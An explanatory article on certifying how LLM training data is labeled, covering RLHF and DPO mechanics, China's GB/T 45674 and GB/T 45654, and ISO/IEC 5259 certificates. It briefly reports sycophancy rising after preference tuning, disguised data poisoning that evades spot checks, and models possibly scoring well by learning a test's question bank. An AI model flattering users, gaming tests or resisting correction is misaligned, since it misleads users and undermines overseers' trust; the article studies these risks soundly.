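# Certifying How Training Data Was Labeled Instead of Testing the Finished Model

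## What labeling does and what a certificate says about it

Data labeling, or annotation, means attaching judgments to data. A labeler, who may be a person or another AI model, marks a photograph as containing a cyclist, rates an answer from one to five, writes a good answer to a question or picks the better of two answers. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use such labels to turn a program that only continues text into one that answers questions, declines some requests and responds in a certain manner. Labels are therefore one of the main influences on a model's alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover.

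Tests of whether a model is aligned cover only some of the situations it will meet. Instead of testing the finished model, an outside body could certify how its training data was labeled, checking who the labelers were, what instructions they followed and who corrected their mistakes. China already has a national standard for labeling generative AI data, some labeling companies hold certificates, and the European Union's AI Act contains requirements on data labeling. How strong such a certificate is as evidence of alignment depends on what happens between the labeling and the model's behavior.

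### How a label becomes behavior

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of unlabeled text until it predicts well how a passage continues. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that a model at this stage, called pre-training, tends to reproduce whatever patterns its text contained, including harmful ones. Developers use labels in the later stages, called post-training.

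In an invented example, a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a headache together with blood-pressure tablets. Answer A is a short, cheerful yes, on the grounds that ibuprofen is an ordinary painkiller. Answer B is three times as long and includes a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it, along with advice to speak to a pharmacist first.

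Labels can serve as example answers. A labeler writes an answer like B, and training changes the model's internal numbers to make B a more probable response to that question. Training reduces the average of −log p(B | question) over all the examples. For each example, this term falls to zero as the probability of B approaches one. This stage is usually called supervised fine-tuning.

To produce preference data, the labeler sees both answers and picks B. Coyne breaks the classic procedure, reinforcement learning with human feedback, into four steps. First, labelers rank outputs. If several people ranked the same outputs, the developer then combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. Next, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more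 likely.

The reward model gets its scores from comparisons alone. In the standard formula, the probability that a labeler prefers B to A is 1 / (1 + e^−(s(B) − s(A))), where s is the score. If B scores two points above A, the formula predicts that labelers will choose B about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model then replaces the labelers on questions that no labeler has seen. But the record does not include the reason for choosing B. B's warning about blood pressure, its mention of a pharmacist and its length would each explain the choice, so a reward model that favored long answers would also fit this label.

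Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) do this in *Human or Synthetic?* with direct preference optimization, which compares the model with a frozen copy from the start of the stage. Let Δ be the logarithm of the factor by which B's probability has changed since then, minus the same logarithm for A. Training minimizes −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the function that turned score differences into probabilities above, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. If B becomes twice as likely and A half as likely, Δ is log 4, or about 1.4, and the loss falls. The label determines which answer training makes more likely and which less likely, and here too it includes no reason for the choice.

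### Who does the labeling

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that one human preference label costs about $1.30, while a pair of answers that AI models both write and label costs between one and two cents. When they trained three open models on each kind of data, a few hundred dollars' worth of AI-labeled pairs produced most of the improvement that such data could give. Human-labeled data did better on general helpfulness only at a budget of $13,000, and only for two of the three models. It never did better on summarization.

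An AI model graded these contests, which may have biased the results toward data from other AI models. Two members of the team therefore graded 50 comparisons per task by hand. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and with the AI grader 72% and 76% of the time. On summarization, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, less often than either agreed with the AI grader. Fifty comparisons is a small sample, but it gives some idea of how imprecise human judgment is as a standard.

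The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so outsiders can examine who or what labeled it. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate candidate answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. They averaged the four ratings, took the top answer as the preferred one and drew the rejected one from the rest. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the next generation, which went through the same sequence of example answers, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, but with different preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down that data by source. In 125,000 pairs, the preferred answer came from the model Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size, and nobody compared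 the two answers. In the ibuprofen case, B would be the preferred answer because the bigger model wrote it. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more came from conversations of several turns. The breakdown lists no human labelers. Commercial developers rarely publish such figures, so it is harder to establish how much of their data humans labeled.

Developers do not need a judge when a question has a checkable answer. The last stage of OLMo 2's training used sets of mathematics problems, for which a program can compare the model's answer with the known one. A program cannot check an answer to the ibuprofen question that way. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes AI judges that were trained to imitate a stronger "gold-standard" judge and then used to guide the training of other models on questions of this kind.

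A certifier who visited such a developer would spend less time on workers and more on which model judged, what prompt it was given, and what rule turned its ratings into pairs. People still make those choices. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, list the decisions behind labels: what backgrounds and expertise labelers should have, whether to use crowd workers or AI, what to write in the guidelines, how to resolve disagreements, and how to control quality. The labeling pipeline is the whole process, from recruiting labelers and writing the labeling rules to reviewing and delivering the data.

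### Who checks whom

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the terms used in certification. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a product, process, body of data, person or organization meets stated requirements.

| Term | Meaning | Example from labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic by a set procedure | Experts relabel 500 pairs and count how often they agree with the original labels |
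| Inspection | Examining the object and judging whether it meets the requirements | A reviewer reads a batch of labeled pairs against the labeling rules |
| Audit | Gathering records and other information and evaluating them objectively | An auditor compares work logs with the written procedure |
| Certification | An independent body's statement that the object meets the requirements | A certification body issues a certificate to a labeling company |
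| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a certification body, laboratory or inspection body is competent and impartial | An accreditation body approves the certification body |

Tests of the finished model yield outcome evidence, while everything in the table's right-hand column is process evidence about the model, because it concerns how the model was made.

Certification also requires a third-party assessor, one that is independent of the labeling company and has no interest in the labels as a user. A labeling company that vouches for its own work is a first party, and its statement is only a declaration. An AI developer that buys the labels and audits its supplier is a second party.

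Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies and, for the most part, one another. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, explain that accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the relevant standard and are evaluated by staff from similar organizations. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2026) and its sister organization for laboratories, and it keeps peer evaluation as the basis of trust. A labeling certificate can therefore have several layers of institutions above it, but only the lowest, the certification body, looks at the labels.

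Carnahan and Phelps also give an example of a certificate with the wrong scope. A standard that covers only a coffee pot's cord cannot ensure that the pot is electrically safe, because the heating element can be dangerous too. Scope matters for labeling because many certificates cover management systems. For these, auditors check an organization's documented policies and whether the organization follows them, so a company can hold one without any auditor having examined the labels used to train a particular model. ISO/IEC add that a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

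### Three ways to regulate a product

Any certificate depends on a set of requirements. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguish three kinds in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can prescribe the process, set an outcome the maker must achieve, or require the maker to plan for and manage its own risks.

Carnahan and Phelps illustrate two of these with water pipes. One standard might require copper of a given gauge and diameter, which would rule out stainless steel. Another might state only the pressure that a pipe must withstand and let the maker decide how to meet it. Under management-based regulation, the maker would have to study how its pipes could fail, write a plan to prevent those failures, follow it, and revise it when it falls short. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* has a further category for general duties and liability, where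 the law penalizes harm once it occurs.

A prescriptive rule for labeling might require three labelers per pair and a senior reviewer for every tenth pair. A management-based rule would require the company to work out for itself how its labels could go wrong. An outcome rule would apply to the finished model, for instance by limiting how often it gives dangerous medical advice. A requirement that 95% of labels match an expert's is easy to mistake for this kind of rule because it sets an outcome for the data, but it governs only the process by which the model is made. A certificate for labeling can't cover more than that process.

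According to The Regulatory Review's *Types of Regulation* (2016), interest in the management-based approach is strongest where the regulated institutions differ widely and the goals are diffuse and hard to measure, as they are in alignment. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for this approach to AI in general, because the uses of AI are too varied and change too fast for fixed rules, and regulators often cannot specify in advance which outputs to forbid. They think firms should instead document their goals, search for possible failures and open their records to auditors. They point to reductions in toxic pollution and foodborne illness after similar rules in other industries, but concede that good results are never guaranteed.

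The obvious objection to management-based rules is that a firm can write the plan, file the reports and change nothing. Where outcomes are easy to measure, somebody will notice. Alignment is a candidate for these rules because its outcomes are hard to measure, but that also makes it hard to find out whether the rules are working.

### Three questions between the certificate and the model

A certified pipeline leads to an aligned model only if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

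1. Did the labeling happen as recorded?
2. Did the labeling rules ask for the right thing?
3. Did the model learn what the labels show?

Auditors are used to checking records. The file on the ibuprofen pair might list a nurse as having compared the answers and chosen B, when a crowd worker clicked B after three seconds or had a chatbot choose. Auditors can detect this through work logs, interviews and spot checks. ISO/IEC call this verification, which means confirming claims about things that have already happened. They distinguish it from validation, which concerns whether a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Even verification can be inconclusive in labeling, because a label that looks wrong is weak evidence of careless work when two careful people agree on only 60% or 80% of cases.

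Now suppose the rules require labelers to prefer the friendlier answer. A is then the correct label. Every record is true and every labeler has followed the rules, but training pushes the model toward reassuring people about drug interactions. Quality checks that measure consistency will not catch this. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI tools that sort policy documents by topic, distinguishes reliability (getting consistent results) from validity (measuring the intended thing). Neither stable results nor agreement with human coders is enough to show that a tool suits its purpose.

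Coyne's analysis makes this harder, because what counts as a good rule depends on the labelers' role. If they are extending the designers' judgment to new cases, the designers can overrule them at will. If they are supplying evidence about facts, a pharmacist's label on the ibuprofen pair is better evidence than a passer-by's. They may also be acting as representatives of the public, with some authority of their own. High agreement among labelers is a good sign in the first two cases, but there is no reason to expect it among representatives of a divided public, and a certifier who insisted on it there would reward the wrong pipeline.

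Finally, even if the records are honest and the rules sensible, the model may still learn something else from the labels. Training on pairs like A and B could produce a model that recommends a pharmacist to a user who needs an ambulance. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a similar problem in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with what users assert) more than doubled after the preference stage and stayed up through the reinforcement learning that followed. The pairs built from a strong and a weak model raised the rate more than the pairs that GPT had judged. As the title indicates, data with no visible connection to flattery can have this effect, so an inspector could read the pairs and find nothing to object to.

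Coglianese and Crum sort AI failures in a similar way, comparing them to a dog whose owner trained it to bite, a dog with a well-meaning owner but bad training, and a dog that disobeys. They leave out false records, which become a concern once a certificate is worth having.

### How much a certificate should change anyone's mind

"Assurance" is a vague word, and a likelihood ratio makes it exact. A certificate gives meaningful assurance of alignment to the extent that an aligned model is likelier to have one than a misaligned model is:

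likelihood ratio = P(certificate | aligned) / P(certificate | misaligned)

A ratio of 1 means the certificate carries no information about alignment. Multiplying the ratio by the prior odds of alignment gives the odds after seeing the certificate.

This example uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, treats alignment as yes or no. Suppose that 95% of aligned models and 80% of misaligned ones come from pipelines that can earn a certificate. A certificate then multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. If someone gave the model a 70% chance of being aligned beforehand, the odds were 7 to 3, or about 2.33. The certificate raises them to about 2.77, a probability of about 73%.

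Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 models, 700 are aligned, and 665 of those have certificates. Of the 300 misaligned models, 240 also have certificates. The 60 that failed certification may be those where an auditor found that the labeling didn't match the record. The other 240 have truthful certificates but are misaligned because the rules were bad or the model learned something other than what the labels showed.

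More diligence by the makers of aligned models would hardly help. Even if all 700 aligned models had certificates, the probability that a certified model is aligned would still be only about 74%. To raise it to 90% while still certifying 95% of aligned models, certifiers would have to cut the number of certified misaligned models from 240 to about 74. Stricter record checks could not achieve this, because those 240 models have clean records. A refusal is fairly informative. Of the 95 models without a certificate, 35 are aligned, so learning that a pipeline failed should lower the estimate from 70% to about 37%.

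The ratio also depends on what one already knows. If ordinary tests of the finished models would have exposed the same 60 failures, the certificate adds nothing for anyone who has seen the test results. It adds most when it rules out failures that testing cannot find, which is the reason regulators give for approving aircraft software based on how it was developed.

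## China's national standard for labeling generative AI data

China's national standard for labeling generative AI data, GB/T 45674, took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it that April as *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025). The T marks a recommended standard, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. But Chinese regulation already imposes duties on labeling. *China's Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*, a briefing from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the standard as practical measures for meeting those duties. The drafters included the national computer emergency response center, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as well as Baidu, Alibaba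 Cloud and Huawei Cloud, which build generative AI themselves.

The standard distinguishes functional labels, used to train a model to do a task, from safety labels, used to train it to respond safely. In one example of a functional label, a traveler asks about Beijing and the sample answer describes the city's history and sights. In one safety example, a user wants to download pirated software. The good answer declines the request, cites copyright law and suggests free alternatives. The bad answer, which developers can pair with the good one as preference data, gives download addresses and a warning about viruses.

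### Logs, rules and people

Labelers must work on a secure platform that logs their actions in enough detail to trace the data's history. An assessor checks that the log shows the time, the user and the action, then performs some typical operations to see whether the platform records them correctly. Each correction needs its own entry, with the old and new labels, the people responsible and the times. In the ibuprofen example, such a log could reveal that a crowd worker picked answer B after three seconds, but not that a labeler had pasted both answers into a chatbot in another window or that a stranger was using a nurse's account.

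A company must write separate labeling rules for functional and safety labels, stating the goal, data format, method and measures of quality. The functional rules must include good and bad examples and guide labelers toward truthful, accurate, objective and varied data. The safety rules must show labelers how to answer a risky prompt in a way that avoids the risk and steers the user in a positive direction.

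These requirements partly check whether the rules asked for the right thing. A company that told its labelers to prefer the friendlier answer would have trouble complying, because the cheerful answer A fails on accuracy. The standard lists a personal style among the defects reviewers should look for, unless the task calls for one. It also lists long-windedness, which might count against B. The company still decides how to weigh a missing warning against a long answer, and the ibuprofen label depends on that choice.

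Before they start, labelers must take a training course and pass an exam on the law, the labeling rules, the tools, data security and how to recognize risks. The company must repeat the training and exam at intervals and whenever the rules change significantly, and it must suspend or remove anyone who fails. These requirements suit human labelers, but the standard's definition of labeling also includes automated labeling. The standard has no equivalent of the exam for an AI judge and requires only that the AI tools that help with automated labeling comply with the laws on generative AI services.

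The standard divides the people into four roles:

- Labelers produce the labels.
- Reviewers check them for quality and safety.
- Arbitrators make the final decision when several labelers disagree, and keep a record of it.
- Supervisors spot-check the work of the others and watch for security problems.

The standard bars anyone from both labeling and reviewing in the same task. The April 2024 draft, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), barred anyone from holding more than one role in a task, but the final text allows a reviewer to also be the supervisor. People in all four roles can be employees of the company that sells the labels, which makes this a first-party conformity assessment.

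### The thresholds

The standard also sets numerical limits, and the most prominent one changed tenfold between the draft and the final text.

| Requirement | 2024 draft | Final standard | Needed to pass an assessment under the final standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safety labels | At least 30% of fine-tuning labels | At least 3% of all labels | No |
| Safety labels for each type of risk | No number | At least 200 | No |
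| A reviewer approves every safety label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Batch is void if more than 5% of safety labels fail review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Functional batch is void if a spot check finds illegal or harmful content | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Chinese text uses 宜 ("should") for the 3% and the 200, and 应 ("shall") for the reviews and the voiding of batches. The two figures are therefore recommendations, and the standard itself is also a recommended one. An assessor looks up the share of safety labels, but that share is not among the results needed for a pass, and the 200 does not appear in the assessment method.

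For smaller datasets, the minimum of 200 labels per risk is more demanding than the 3% share. The standard refers to a list of 31 risks, so the minimum comes to 6,200 labels if no label counts twice. That is 6.2% of a dataset of 100,000 labels. The 3% share requires more than 6,200 only in datasets of over about 207,000 labels.

There seems to be no published reason for the change from 30% to 3%. SESEC's briefing reports that companies were piloting the draft and that the lead drafter planned to widen its scope, add requirements on data sources and improve verification methods. The European Chamber's *Information and Communication Technology Working Group and Cybersecurity Sub-Working Group Submitted Comments* (2024) mentions "inconsistencies and unclear guidelines" in the draft. Neither document mentions the 30% figure.

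Cost is a plausible explanation for the reduction, though this is a guess. In a dataset of a million fine-tuning labels, human reviewers would have to approve 300,000 safety labels at 30%, compared with 30,000 at 3%. The reduction may not be exactly tenfold, because the draft's percentage applied to fine-tuning data and the final one applies to labels in general.

### What an assessor examines

Section 9 of the standard sets out an assessment method that a customer or an outside body can use. It covers the platform, the rules, the people and the verification of labels. For each, it lists what to examine and what the assessor should find. A company meets the requirements only if the assessor finds every expected result.

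The assessor mostly reads records: security reports, labeling rules, training materials, exam results, task assignments, arbitration decisions and logs of corrections. The assessor checks even the 5% limit through records, by looking at whether the company voided the batches that exceeded it. The assessor also inspects the workplace for access controls and tries out the platform.

Only part of the section on verification requires the assessor to examine the data. The assessor checks whether functional labels contain risky content, whether prompts make sense, whether answers are accurate and useful, and whether the good answers in the safety data are in fact safe. Section 9 doesn't specify how many labels to read or what proportion must be satisfactory. The expected result is that functional data contains no risky content, which an assessor could establish for 100,000 labels only by reading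 all of them.

The 2024 draft had a shorter method. An assessor would have questioned randomly chosen labelers about the rules and the risks, then drawn random samples of the labeled data, by hand and with software, to find the pass rate. The draft gave no sample sizes either. In the final version, the assessor reads exam results instead of questioning the labelers. The draft was better in this respect, because a company can fake exam results more easily than it can coach its whole workforce for an interview.

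### What a spot check can find

Reviewers check every safety label but only a sample of functional labels. Functional labels can make up 97% of a dataset that follows the 3% recommendation, so the sample size matters a great deal.

Suppose that 50 of 100,000 labels are harmful, or one in 2,000. The chance that a random draw misses them all is 0.9995. If the reviewer draws 1,000 labels, the chance of missing every time is 0.9995^1000, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of finding at least one. In general, with h harmful labels among N and a sample of n, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

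1 − (1 − h/N)^n

| Labels sampled out of 100,000 | 5 are harmful | 50 are harmful | 500 are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 4,000 | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The table's figures hold only if reviewers recognize every harmful label they see. If they recognize four in five, the 39% falls to 33%. Deliberate data corruption is one of the standard's stated concerns, and someone doing it would try to make the harmful labels look ordinary.

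The standard voids an entire batch over one illegal item but doesn't fix the batch size, which determines how much data is discarded. If the company splits its 100,000 labels into 100 batches and samples ten labels from each, it still reads 1,000 labels and still has about a 39% chance of finding a harmful one. When it finds one, it discards only that batch of 1,000 labels, and nearly all of the other 49 harmful labels stay in the data.

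Reviewing every safety label avoids the sampling problem, but the result then depends on how strict the reviewers are. Suppose a batch of 1,000 safety labels contains 60 bad ones and the reviewer notices 48. At 4.8%, the batch passes, the company corrects those 48, and the other 12 go into training. A more careful reviewer who noticed 51 would void the whole batch. The company pays the reviewer in either case, and the more careful reviewer costs it more.

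### Testing the model as well

GB/T 45674 does not require anyone to examine the model trained on the labels, but its companion standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654, does. The same agencies issued both on the same day, and GB/T 45654 is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. It briefly repeats the main labeling requirements, and its method for checking them is again mostly a review of documents, including at least ten sets of task records.

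To test the model, the assessor needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. People grade the answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, chosen at random, and software grades the answers to at least 1,000. In both tests, at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

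A thousand questions are too few to find rare harmful labels reliably, but they measure the rate of acceptable answers quite well. A model with 88% acceptable answers would reach the 90% mark by luck only about 3% of the time. The test's weakness is the source of its questions. According to SESEC, providers carry out the assessment themselves when they register a service and submit the report to the regulator. GB/T 45654 also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, and its test method does not require the final questions to be new to the model. A high score may therefore mean that the model has learned the questions in the bank.

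People also test the training data by checking a sample of at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images. At least 96% of the sample must be free of illegal and harmful content. The dataset with 50 harmful labels in 100,000 would pass easily, since 99.95% of it is clean. This test can catch a carelessly filtered dataset, but not a small number of dangerous examples.

Passing both standards is better evidence than passing the labeling standard alone, because the output test can catch a model that learned the wrong thing from good labels. But the output test catches only failures that appear in a single answer to a question about a risk on a known list.

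### What counts as safe

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including their health and privacy. The fifth group contains two risks, inaccurate content and unhelpful content, which apply to sensitive services such as medical information. The ibuprofen question could fall under either the fourth or fifth group.

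The first group covers terrorism, pornography and the promotion of violence, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism and harm to the "national image". CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), an overview from a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's worries about output the Communist Party finds objectionable. A model must also give acceptable answers to questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't comply by having it refuse to discuss politics.

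Under a certificate based on this standard, a label can be "safe" without being truthful. A labeler might write an evasive answer to a question about a political protest, a reviewer might approve it, and both would have followed the rules. The trained model would then behave as the state and perhaps the developer intend, but not as a user who wanted a straight answer would want.

The list also omits many common alignment concerns. None of the 31 risks covers a model that flatters its users, conceals what it is doing or resists correction. The rules for functional labels require accuracy and usefulness, which overlap with alignment, but a pipeline could fully comply with GB/T 45674 without producing any labels about those three failures.

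### Enforcement and effect

The full final text of GB/T 45674 was hard to obtain at first. CSET had still not seen a public copy when it published its overview in December 2025, seven weeks after the standard took effect. CSET also found it unclear how far companies would follow the standards while rushing to release new models.

There are some signs of uptake. CECC's *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025), a draft industry guideline on compliance in AI data labeling, lists GB/T 45674 among the documents needed to apply the guideline. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's new national standard* reports the standards committee's claim that companies had widely adopted an earlier document on which GB/T 45654 builds, though the committee is not a neutral judge of its own work.

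Registration gives regulators a chance to examine companies' assessments. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 generative AI services had completed national filing by the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports another 48 for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert reports 72 more for March and April. These figures cover only completed filings, so they don't show how many companies failed or whether labeling was ever the reason.

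Much of the enforcement that makes the news concerns the labeling of AI-generated content so that viewers can recognize it, rather than the labeling of training data. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports penalties for this offense. HexCode's *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026) lists cases from a batch that the internet regulator published in September, including content labeling violations but none involving the labeling of training data.

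Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that, in a national campaign against the misuse of AI, the authorities removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and acted against over 2,400 websites and apps. According to the regulator, chatbot services including Doubao and Qwen tightened their review of training content as well as output. The report gives no details of what they changed.

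*China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It describes a nationwide inspection whose results the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published in December 2026. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the sourcing, labeling or use of training data. The bureau did not name the companies or say how many it had inspected. The figure combines three kinds of problem, so anywhere from almost none to all of those companies could have had labeling problems. The inspections show that the police are checking training data, and that a company's registration is weak evidence that its data is in order.

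Evidence that the standard has affected the models is harder to find. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Chinese models from before and after the standard, or of companies that do and do not follow it.

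## Certificates for labeling companies

A labeling company can also seek a certificate even when no government requires one. DEKRA, a German testing and certification company, awarded one to LTS Group, which works on AI and driver-assistance systems. According to DEKRA's *Are AI and data labeling the missing pieces*, its experts used DEKRA's own AI Audit tool to assess how LTS Group labels images, video, text and 3D sensor data. They concluded that LTS Group met the requirements of ISO/IEC 5259-4.

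### A certificate based on guidance

ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations, published ISO/IEC 5259-4 in July 2024. ISO/IEC (2024) describe it as guidance on processes for data quality, including "common organizational approaches for training data labelling". The European edition, ISO/IEC (2025), has the same text. The contents list reproduced by SIST (2025), the Slovenian standards institute, includes a clause on labeling that covers mostly the same topics as the Chinese standard: written specifications, roles, tools, task assignment, process control, quality checks and revision of results.

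No heading in that list mentions preference data. Reinforcement learning has its own clause, about a page long. A company whose workers compare chatbot answers could follow the general advice, but it might have to work out for itself what makes a comparison good.

In the final draft of the standard, data is good if it meets the organization's own requirements for a given context (ISO/IEC, 2024). Labels that faithfully follow a bad rule therefore count as good data.

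The draft's principles are recommendations. An organization "should" write down its principles for data quality, considering factors such as whether the data suits the task, fairness, and the well-being of the people who label it. But certification means confirming that stated requirements are met. To certify LTS Group against such guidance, DEKRA would have had to decide which recommendations to treat as requirements and what evidence would show that the company met them.

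DEKRA does not seem to have published those decisions. Its account of the assessment also omits the date, the certificate's period of validity, the number of labels its experts examined and the error rate they found. An outsider can't tell whether "text" means marking company names in news articles, ranking chatbot answers or something else. LTS Group's customers may have seen a fuller report, but for anyone else the certificate is weak evidence about the labeling and even weaker evidence about any model trained on the labels.

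DEKRA also does not mention accreditation for this assessment. DEKRA's *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance* announces that it is authorized to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. This assessment uses a different standard, and accreditation, like a certificate, covers only a specific scope.

### Certifying a process

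Part 3 of the same series is a more natural basis for a certificate because it contains requirements. It does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics (ISO/IEC, 2024), so a company chooses its own quality measures and targets. This makes it a voluntary form of management-based regulation.

SGS, a Swiss inspection company, issued what it calls the world's first certificate against Part 3 in November 2025. The recipient, AI Clearing, uses AI to analyze infrastructure projects. According to SGS's *World's First ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification for AI Data Quality Management* (2025), the auditors reviewed how the company acquires and labels data, its quality measures and whether it can trace its datasets. SGS published no error rates either. AI Clearing's chief executive called the audit "a collaborative process that helped us strengthen our systems". Such help is useful to the client, but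 it is also a reason to ask about auditors' incentives.

Certificates like these are fairly new. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) examined seven existing or proposed programs. They certified AI systems, individuals or organizations, but none certified the management of the development process itself. Two of them, a Maltese program and an Australian proposal, included development processes in the review before certifying a system or a company.

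Cihon and colleagues call the way a product was made a "Potemkin attribute", meaning one that outsiders cannot discover without inside information. Nobody can tell by chatting with a model whether a pharmacist or a crowd worker compared its training answers. A certificate can therefore give customers information they can't get any other way, but they have no easy way to check the certifier.

Cihon and colleagues also identify two ways certification fails. A certified company may not do what its certificate describes, or it may do so without advancing the program's purpose. In data labeling, the first failure means that the labeling did not happen as recorded, and the second covers both bad labeling rules and models that learn something unintended. To address the first, they recommend that assessors collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and that they repeat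 their assessments.

LNE, the French national testing laboratory, certifies the process of developing AI. According to LNE's *Certification of processes for AI*, the standard covers design, development, evaluation and maintenance after deployment. Under development, auditors examine the quality of databases, among other things. They return after 12 and 24 months, and the company must renew its certificate after three years. Clients include the data lab of the bank Crédit Agricole.

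LNE's certificate covers more than DEKRA's, because its auditors also look at how a developer tests and maintains its systems. But the requirements apply to the developer's procedures, not the AI's behavior, so the developer defines the specifications that its system must meet. Labeling is also only a small part of the audit, and a labeling project can begin and end between two annual visits.

### How companies measure label quality

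An auditor looking for evidence about the labels themselves will usually find three kinds of checks. The company may mix in gold-standard items, whose answers it already knows, and count how often each labeler gets them right. It may have a second person review finished labels. Or it may give the same items to several labelers and measure how often they agree.

Raw agreement can be misleading when most items belong in one category. Suppose two labelers judge the same 1,000 chatbot answers and each calls 850 of them harmless.

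| | Second labeler: harmless | Second labeler: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler: harmless | 800 | 50 |
| First labeler: harmful | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 900 answers, or 90%. But two people who labeled at random, each calling 85% of answers harmless, would still agree on 74.5% of them. They would both say "harmless" for 72.25% of the answers (0.85 × 0.85) and both say "harmful" for 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15).

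Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In this case, κ is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The lower figure reflects frequent disagreement about which answers were harmful, which the 90% agreement rate obscures. Of the 200 answers that at least one labeler called harmful, the two agreed on only half.

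The same 90% agreement can produce very different kappas. If each labeler called half the answers harmless, kappa would be 0.80. If each called 95% harmless, it would be about −0.05, because the two would never have agreed that an answer was harmful. A certificate that reports only "90% agreement" could describe any of these cases.

A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct. When two labelers disagree on a yes-or-no question with a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 10% of questions, their average error rate is at least 5%. But it could be much higher, because they could both be wrong about any number of the answers they agree on. Two labelers who paste every item into the same chatbot would get a high kappa whether or not the chatbot is right.

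### Which check fits which labels

Gold items and agreement both presuppose a standard for labelers to match, but not every role Coyne describes has one. The role of supplying evidence also has two forms, since the evidence can be about facts or about what a community thinks. The two checks apply to these roles roughly as follows.

| What labelers do | Coyne's example | Gold items written by the designers | Agreement between labelers |
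|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Suitable | Suitable |
| Supply evidence about facts | Is this medication dosage correct? | Only if the designers know the answer | Suitable |
| Supply evidence about the public's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Exercise authority as representatives | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |

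Companies differ on how closely labelers should match their researchers' judgments. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI wanted labelers to reproduce its researchers' preferences and preferred not to keep those who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In work from the same year, Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. A fixed agreement threshold would therefore suit OpenAI's pipeline but not Anthropic's.

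For the last two rows of the table, an auditor would do better to look at recruitment. If a company claims that its labelers represent the public, its records should show how it drew the sample and whether it later removed people for holding unusual views. Nobody could learn these things from the labels alone, so they are a good subject for a process audit.

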